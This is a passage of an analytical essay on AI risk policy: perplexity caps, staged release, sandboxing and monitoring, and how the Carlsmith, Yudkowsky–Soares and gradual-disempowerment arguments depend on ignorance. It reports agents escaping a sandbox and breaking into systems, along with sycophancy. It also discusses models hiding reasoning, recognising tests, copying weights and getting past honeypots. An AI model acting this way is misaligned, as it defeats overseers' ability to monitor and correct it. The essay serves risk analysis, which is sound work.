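A measure closer to ability would avoid some of these problems. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes one based on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. *Perplexity* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the tokens that actually came next, then

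perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a model gives the three tokens of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of their inverses is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64. The cube root of 64 is 4, compared with 1 for a perfect predictor. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

Researchers usually report the logarithm, also called the loss, which here is ln 4, or about 1.39. OpenAI measured its models' loss on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen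 by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a definite milestone. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post sets out two principles: limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer that wants to pass a threshold should have to show that its safeguards are adequate. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The post does not specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance, or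 what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, mainly that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary of his argument, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

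Kaplan also thinks developers could easily get round a limit by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, because it would give those words a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude but are less sure about subtler tricks. Even when developers don't manipulate perplexity, it is hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. If another model divides the three-token sentence above into six tokens and gives the whole sentence the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity is 64^(1/6) = 2 instead of 4, although its prediction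 is no better. Researchers can correct for this by using a common unit of text.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

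In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and that this is becoming less dependable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning down. Gains from reinforcement learning come largely through the written reasoning, where a monitor has some chance of seeing them. A limit on pretraining would therefore hold back progress that is harder to monitor. This is a reasonable argument for limiting perplexity as one measure among several. Such a limit would not help if models learn to disguise their reasoning, and Pachocki acknowledges that they are getting better at manipulating it.

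Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. He fitted a line to 19 reasoning models with public weights to predict each one's score on the Epoch index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best models of this type. He therefore estimates that a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, though the remaining speed could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is not sure that the result transfers to the leading companies' private models. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else.

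### Whether such a limit would stop an unlisted hazard

A limit on perplexity would prevent a hazard that appears only in models with better pretraining than the limit allows, even if nobody had identified the hazard. Mythos Preview's hacking skill may have been such a hazard, since it came from general improvements rather than from training in hacking. A strict enough limit would have delayed it even at a company with no threshold for cyberattack capabilities.

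The difficulty is knowing what counts as low enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on OpenAI's graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Without knowing which abilities come with a log-perplexity of 0.75, nobody can tell whether a limit at that level is safe. Basing the limit on whether people can still monitor the model is a sensible response, because developers can investigate that now without having to forecast every hazard.

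Any such limit would miss other hazards. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update came from changes to the rewards in later training, which pretraining loss does not measure. Perplexity is also an average, so a skill that affects only a little text barely changes it. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns some dangerous subject, and a new model halves its perplexity on those tokens. Its overall log-perplexity falls by ln 2 / 10,000, or about 0.00007, while OpenAI's figure has changed by about 0.2 since GPT-3.5. OpenAI also measures perplexity on code, so its figure might not reflect the improvement at all.

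Larsen and colleagues think later training could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow progress somewhat and could develop into a better standard. That seems right, but a perplexity limit would mostly delay unlisted hazards, and its value as protection against them depends on what developers do with the extra time.

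### Limits on exposure

Developers can also restrict which people and systems a model can reach without changing its abilities. The harm from a flaw depends partly on how many people encounter it and how long it lasts, and developers can reduce both without knowing anything about the flaw.

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a model has an unlisted flaw that seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. Releasing the model to 500 million people at once would harm about 5,000 in the first week. Releasing it to a million people first would harm about ten, which may be enough for somebody to notice. A four-week trial with 10,000 people would do less harm but would probably not reveal the flaw, because the expected number of cases is 0.4 and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

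This kind of learning does not help with a hazard that could kill thousands the first time it occurs, but choosing who can use the model does. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking skill, but the restriction also kept would-be attackers away from anything else dangerous it could do. Choosing users assumes that the danger comes from their intentions, but a trustworthy user can still have an accident or become dependent on a flattering model.

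Isolation protects against the model's own actions during testing. A model running on computers with no outside connection cannot attack other people's systems, whatever its reason for trying. Engineers list the ways out of the test system instead of the hazards, and this list is shorter and describes a system they built themselves. The list can still be wrong. A misconfiguration defeated isolation in Anthropic's tests, and Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software.

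Monitoring depends on a list to varying degrees. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens works only if somebody has listed pathogens, and it will let an unlisted subject through. Monitors that flag general warning signs, or anything unexplained, cover more. A developer needs no list when it stores records. Anthropic could search its old transcripts for break-ins, although it had not stored them with that problem in mind.

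Rules that developers teach a model have the same weakness as topic filters. Pachocki notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident obeyed a rule against manipulating people, but broke into systems in ways that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

The ability to withdraw a model is the most general protection, because it works against any continuing harm that somebody notices. For example, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update before it had a test for sycophancy. But withdrawal cannot undo the release of a pathogen or the theft of a database, and it fails if a model has copied itself elsewhere. It also requires someone with the authority and willingness to act on incomplete evidence.

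A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these limits. It can still test the model in isolation and offer limited access beforehand, but after publication it cannot choose the users, monitor what they do or withdraw the model. This matters more for unlisted hazards than for listed ones, because the developer can test for a listed hazard before publishing, while an unlisted one is likely to be discovered only after release, when the developer can no longer do anything about it.

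### What general limits cost

The main argument for targeted bounds is that they don't restrict a model's other abilities. If a company keeps weapons-related biology out of a model's training, or blocks it in use, students and programmers who use the same model lose little, whereas a cap on overall ability would make the model less useful to all of them. Altman and Brockman acknowledge this in the post that proposes limits, where they credit AI with speeding up science, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattack.

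The need for defence also complicates the comparison, because slower progress can leave people exposed. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to protect against other AI systems, but he warns against letting this become an excuse for recklessness. The argument is strongest when defenders know the threat, as with flaws in existing software. It is weaker for unlisted hazards, because nobody can yet build a defence against them and a more capable model may introduce new ones.

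A cap can also create risks later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays Anthropic's concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call the unused progress an overhang. If a company broke the agreement, or all of them relaxed it at once, ability could jump quickly, and people would have less time to notice new hazards than under steady progress. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research into better pretraining methods too, which would make the cap even broader and more expensive.

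Enforcing limits also has drawbacks. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. The 2026 proposal is much less demanding, since developers would only promise one another to wait at agreed points. But the promise would bind only those who make it, and a company that keeps it may fall behind one that does not.

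Restricting exposure usually sacrifices less than capping ability, because the people with access still get the full benefit and the developer can admit others as evidence accumulates. But it has a political drawback. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* rejects both a world where any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people and one where individuals lack broad access to AI and a few companies control the economy. A company that keeps its best model for chosen partners moves towards the second world, and a small hospital or software project left off the list may be less safe as a result.

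These drawbacks make a permanent general limit hard to justify for a model well below any plausible danger level. They are easier to accept for a few months after a large jump in ability, when the developer knows least about the new model and can learn the most from a small group of users.

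## Which kinds of ignorance the case for catastrophic risk needs

Whether a developer needs an inventory, a short list or a general limit depends on the kind of catastrophe it is trying to prevent. People who warn of catastrophe give several accounts of how it would happen, and ignorance about what models contain matters much more in some accounts than in others.

Two thought experiments help separate these accounts. In the inventory experiment, the developer receives a record of every fact the model holds and every task it can do, with a search tool that instantly answers any question about the record. This removes all ignorance about what the model knows and can do, but it does not show which abilities are hazards or what the model will tend to do.

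In the bounds experiment, the developer learns for certain whether anyone could get the model past the threshold in each domain on its list, and nothing else. Suppose first that the list contains only weapons and cyberattack, the usual examples from people who say a few bounds are enough.

### Misuse

The argument from misuse assumes that somebody wants to cause mass harm, that they lack an ability they need, that a model can supply it, and that nothing stops them from getting it from the model. A single dangerous ability is enough, and it is most worrying when the developer doesn't know about it and so has no reason to guard it.

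A complete inventory of a model's knowledge would reveal a dangerous ability to anyone who asked the right question. A developer worried about novices could look up whether the model can get them through each stage of producing a virus, without relying on stand-in tasks or wondering whether tests had drawn out everything the model can do. But developers would still miss an attack that nobody had imagined, because they wouldn't know to look it up.

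Perfect bounds on dangerous capabilities would work nearly as well as the inventory, with far less to read. If a model is below the biology threshold, it cannot give novices the help they lack, so the case for catastrophic risk fails for biology whatever else the model knows. Hazards that nobody has listed would remain under either approach.

If the model is above a capability threshold, neither a knowledge inventory nor a bound on its capabilities helps much. OpenAI already knows that Astra can break into well-protected systems, but it cannot be sure that its refusals, monitors and access limits will hold against people who try to get round them. The argument from misuse therefore doesn't require ignorance of the model's abilities, because a developer could knowingly release a dangerous model and the safeguards could fail.

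An attacker needs access to a model to misuse it, which gives the developer time to test it first. Barnett and Thiergart point out that even if a dangerous ability appears suddenly, thorough tests could find it before release. The developer could then add safeguards or withhold the model, provided nobody steals it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A misaligned model can do harm without any malicious user. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out this argument in unusual detail. He is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. His premises are that, by 2070:

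1. it will be possible and affordable to build such systems;
2. there will be strong incentives to build and use them;
3. it will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use;
4. some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total;
5. some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity;
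6. this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe. A year later he had raised this to more than 10%. Halving the probability of any one premise halves the overall probability, so we can ask which premises a knowledge inventory or bounds on capabilities would make less likely.

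The premises about feasibility and incentives would be just as plausible if everybody knew exactly what the systems could do, and the last premise is a judgement about value. So only the three premises in the middle might depend on something hidden.

The third premise is about propensity. Carlsmith illustrates it with a system trained to find the exit of a maze. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows. It will find the exit every time until somebody puts the arrow somewhere else. An inventory would show that the system can recognise both arrows and exits, but not which of them it is trying to reach.

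Similarly, suppose a company hiring an accountant has a complete list of what each candidate knows. Every good candidate will know how to embezzle, because keeping a company's books requires understanding how money could be stolen from it. The company still needs to know which candidates would embezzle.

Carlsmith counts ignorance about knowledge and abilities as part of the problem. He writes that developers have to experiment with a system to learn "what it knows, what it can do, and how it is liable to behave". A complete inventory would settle the first two, but not how the system will behave. But he doesn't think a lack of insight into the system's workings is the fundamental difficulty, because even with that insight, people might be unable to predict an agent much more sophisticated than they are.

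Behavioural tests can miss the behaviour they are meant to catch. Carlsmith relays a story about the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit replication rates in the simulated organisms he was studying. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating while in it. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs, and the organisms evolved to speed up their replication only some of the time, so some still got through. Selection kept whatever passed, so the organisms did not need to understand the test or want anything. A system that understood its tests and had something to gain from passing could be much better at getting through them.

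Perfect bounds on weapons and cyberattack would weaken the fifth premise, since both are obvious ways to take power. But an AI could still gain power by making money, persuading people, or accepting responsibilities that people hand over. Carlsmith suggests extending the same approach by building specialised systems. A system that excels at a particular kind of science, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. He also expects strong pressure against such limits, because general systems adapt better to new tasks and developers have strong incentives to keep making their best systems more capable.

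Part of his argument doesn't depend on ignorance. A developer may suspect that a system will seek power and use it anyway, for profit or because a rival is about to launch something similar. Most of the harm would fall on other people, as it does with carbon emissions. Better information would stop a careful developer but might not stop one with these incentives.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on minds that nobody designed

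Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, reach a much stronger conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' 2025 summary of the book, they hold that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. MIRI's *The Problem* makes a similar case and puts the chance of human extinction at over 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

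*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* divides the book's argument into four claims: developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques, the resulting systems will not be aligned with human survival, a misaligned superintelligence would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final and come with no usable warning.

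The second claim rests on the idea that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts because ancestors with a slight urge to hide food were more likely to survive the winter. Storing food as part of a plan to have descendants would have required a far more sophisticated brain, so the urge evolved first. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to work similarly, keeping whatever mechanism most easily produces the right behaviour. They see the flattery of recent chatbots as an early example, since user approval rewards a model for pleasing people as well as for helping them.

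On this account, developers neither know nor control a system's goals, and an inventory of what the system knows and can do would not change that. With an inventory of goals, a developer who saw a bad goal could refuse to use the system, even without knowing how to correct the goal, and the argument could no longer rely on the claim that there will be no usable warning. If any inventory is essential to safety, it is the inventory of goals. It might be much shorter than a list of facts, but nobody yet knows how to write it.

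Yudkowsky and Soares support research on reading models' internal workings but think it has a very long way to go. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* describes how the research lab Transluce studied a small model that said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the most active parts of the network were associated with dates, Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

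Yudkowsky applauded this, but he and Soares contrast it with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, whose engineers could have explained every number in it. They add that someone who can read a system's thoughts can't necessarily rearrange them. MIRI argues that there are no separate "badness" circuits to find, because the machinery that makes a system persist with a difficult job would also make it treat human interference as an obstacle. On this view, someone reading the inventory would find planning skill, persistence and an understanding of people, all of which the developer wanted.

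The argument also doesn't depend on any particular kind of unlisted hazard. A beginner playing Stockfish, a leading chess program, can't say which moves will beat them but can be sure of losing. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would put humanity in the same position. If so, adding hazards to a list would do little good, because the list would remain incomplete as long as the superintelligence was better than humans at finding strategies.

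In chess, though, both sides start with equal pieces. A beginner with a full set might well beat Stockfish if Stockfish had only a king and a pawn. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* makes a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It argues that the book's weakest step is the one from superhuman intelligence to the power to kill everyone, and that Yudkowsky and Soares greatly underestimate how easily people will keep control.

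Other critics dispute the claim about goals. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares training a model for a task to animal breeding, not to natural selection. Breeders choose the traits they want, and they have produced many generations of friendly dogs. The comparison is persuasive for systems whose behaviour developers can observe and correct, but less so for a system that can tell when developers are watching. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers vague theory and parables instead of evidence. A review in Lawfare finds that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one.

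None of these objections depends on developers knowing what their models contain. The two sides disagree about what such systems would try to do and whether they would succeed, and a complete list of the facts in the models would not resolve most of that disagreement.

Perfect bounds on a model's weapons and cyberattack capabilities would not settle whether the case for catastrophic risk is right. MIRI uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including science and war. Such an AI would be far above the danger thresholds for both capabilities, and the bounds would correctly show that it was dangerous. They might also correctly show that a weaker model was safe, but Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that result because their argument is about the model's successors.

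### Losing influence without losing control of any model

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI system to deceive anyone or suddenly become more capable. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

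If AI does most of the work, these ties weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. A remedy in one area may cause problems in another. For example, state support for people who have lost their wages makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Eventually, people might be unable to influence what happens or even meet their basic needs.

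This doesn't depend on hidden abilities. A company replaces its accountants with a model because it can see that the model does the accounts well. A complete inventory might speed up the process by helping employers decide which jobs to hand over. Perfect bounds on weapons and cyberattack capabilities wouldn't prevent it. Knowing the models' propensities wouldn't solve the problem either, since Kulveit and colleagues think society could drift away from human interests even while each system follows its instructions.

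The argument involves some ignorance about society, since nobody has a good measure of how much influence people have lost. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much popular culture people still create. Studying a model would not provide any of these figures.

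*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tracked signs in ordinary chatbot conversations that users were adopting distorted beliefs, or making judgements and taking actions that did not reflect their own values. By November 2025, about 4% of interactions showed moderate user vulnerability, one factor that might make these problems worse. Severe cases were rare but gradually increasing. The study shows that researchers can measure the problem without an inventory. It is only weak early evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because it concerns individuals and the rise may partly reflect changes in who uses chatbots or what they discuss.

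The main objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People organise and act on what they expect to happen. He points out that a healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Expectations about AI could likewise lead to restrictions, or to severe conflict before the technology people fear arrives.

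Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some resistance but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička's objection suggests that a smooth decline is less likely, but not that the future is safer overall, because he expects other kinds of upheaval.

### When the list includes loss of control

Defenders of short lists can fairly object that the bounds experiment has been too narrow, since most of the lists compared earlier also include loss of control, automated AI research or both. Suppose the developer has perfect bounds in those areas too. If a model can neither escape human control nor build a successor that could, its goals no longer matter much. This is the best reply to the argument from misalignment, and it is logically sound. For a model below those thresholds, the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise would be close to zero.

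The reply was attractive because bounds cover only a few narrow domains. Loss of control may not be such a domain, because keeping a model below the threshold could also remove skills that many users want. With weapons-related biology, most users would lose very little. MIRI cites an early Anthropic threshold for a model that could clearly copy itself, gather resources and escape shutdown indefinitely outside the laboratory. To copy itself, a model has to install software on unfamiliar computers. To gather resources, it has to earn money or obtain it in some other way, and to avoid shutdown, it has to predict what people will do and plan around them. A company that wants a model to run its computers, make sales and manage long projects needs it to have much the same skills.

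Automated AI research also overlaps with ordinary work. It involves writing programs, designing experiments and interpreting the results, so a model that was very bad at all of these would also be a poor software engineer. Bounds on loss of control and on AI research are therefore largely limits on general ability, with most of the drawbacks of such limits.

Some parts are narrower, such as the ability to hide reasoning or to recognise a test. Few customers need a model that is good at either, so a developer could try to limit these abilities while others improve. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats situational awareness as a precondition of the argument, separate from power-seeking itself. Bounds on stealth and situational awareness are therefore worth having, and Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on them. But Carlsmith suspects that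 current techniques may push systems towards strategic awareness whether or not anybody asks for it.

These bounds also have to come earlier than bounds on misuse. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful misaligned model could do harm during training or while its developer is using it internally, for example by copying its weights to an unmonitored server, so testing the finished model might come too late. Developers hope to get a warning from *precursor capabilities*, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones.

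Barnett and Thiergart object that the precursor might appear only shortly before the dangerous ability, or at the same time if one improvement produces both. Suppose a developer tests every four months and the precursor appears three months before the dangerous ability. If the precursor appears in the first month after a test, the dangerous ability will appear before the next test. That would happen one time in four, even if every test were perfect.

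Once a model crosses the threshold, the bound no longer protects anyone. The risk from such a model is roughly

chance that it could take control × chance that it would try × chance that nobody stops it

Below the threshold, the capability factor is zero, so the model's propensity and the quality of the safeguards make no difference. Above it, suppose that safeguards miss one attempt in ten. If there is a 5% chance that the model would try, the risk is 0.5%. But if nobody knows whether that chance is 0.05% or 50%, the risk could be anywhere from 0.005% to 5%. Ignorance about propensity, which was harmless below the threshold, is now the largest source of uncertainty. A bound on loss of control therefore postpones the need to know how likely a model is to try, which is valuable if developers use the time to find out.

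Evaluators can set up "honeypots", situations in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. Barnett and Thiergart point out that bad behaviour in a honeypot proves a model is misaligned, but good behaviour cannot prove it is aligned. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing in September 2026 that "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". He called for new techniques, such as looking inside the model. Google DeepMind has released tools for comparing the reasoning a model communicates with its internal state. Researchers using them this way look for signs of what the model is really doing and can ignore nearly everything else it knows.

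### How much a decision-maker has to understand

A developer will never understand everything about a model, so it needs a way to decide which gaps matter. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that decision-makers keep a register of what they don't understand. For each entry, they record how well they understand it, from "not at all" to "fully", and whether the decision depends on it. If the decision doesn't depend on it, they note the gap and proceed, which the paper calls "felicitous ignorance". If it does, they must learn more, explain why they can trust someone else's understanding, or postpone the decision.

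Four of the paper's contributors tested this on an imaginary company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants a Gemini coding agent to write their software. They judged that the decision-maker could remain ignorant of the model's internal architecture, but not of how well the human and automated checks on its code perform. The decision depended on whether those checks worked, and the decision-maker understood only what they were for.

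Another entry covers ways the agent could fail that nobody can list. The decision depended on these too, so the team limited how much harm any failure could do. Physical safeguards on a robot can stop it from hitting someone whether the faulty code came from a mistake, sabotage or a cause nobody had considered. Limiting harm is a good way to deal with unlisted hazards where it is possible, but it is much harder to do for a model that can persuade people or design a pathogen.

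The exercise changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to adopt the agent for general use to only whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. That is a useful result from a few pages of record-keeping, but the company was fictional, and nobody took the tests the team had devised to check the decision-maker's understanding.

A register is also a list and can have gaps. One team member recorded the wider harm that might follow if a whole industry relied on AI-written code for safety-critical products. Since this did not affect the immediate decision, the team member referred the problem to the colleague who was considering whether RobotCorp was asking the right question. That colleague's register reads "None identified". Gradual loss of influence could go unexamined in the same way, with each organisation reasonably treating it as outside its own decision.

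The paper also sketches how its method would apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It treats the statement that nobody can inspect or list a system's learned goals as a simplification that is "true enough" for now, and calls for more research into whether it will stay true. No superintelligence exists to test, so the evidence has to come from theory and analogy. The paper also notes that their book's framing leaves out other routes to disaster, including human malice and the erosion of institutions.

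The table shows which kinds of ignorance each argument in this section depends on and what happens to that argument in the two experiments.

| Argument | Items | Abilities | Hazards | Propensity | With a complete inventory | With perfect bounds on weapons and cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a listed danger | No | Often | No | No | Fails if the ability is absent; otherwise depends on safeguards | Fails below the threshold; otherwise depends on safeguards |
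| Misuse of an unlisted danger | No | Partly | Yes | No | Survives unless somebody recognises the danger | Survives, except where it shares a bottleneck with a listed danger |
| Carlsmith on power-seeking | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Largely survives | Weaker, but survives unless loss of control is bounded too |
| Yudkowsky and Soares on superintelligence | No | No | Partly | Yes | Survives, unless the inventory includes goals | Survives, because a superintelligence would exceed the bounds |
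| Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment | No | No | About society, not the model | No | Survives, and might happen faster | Survives |
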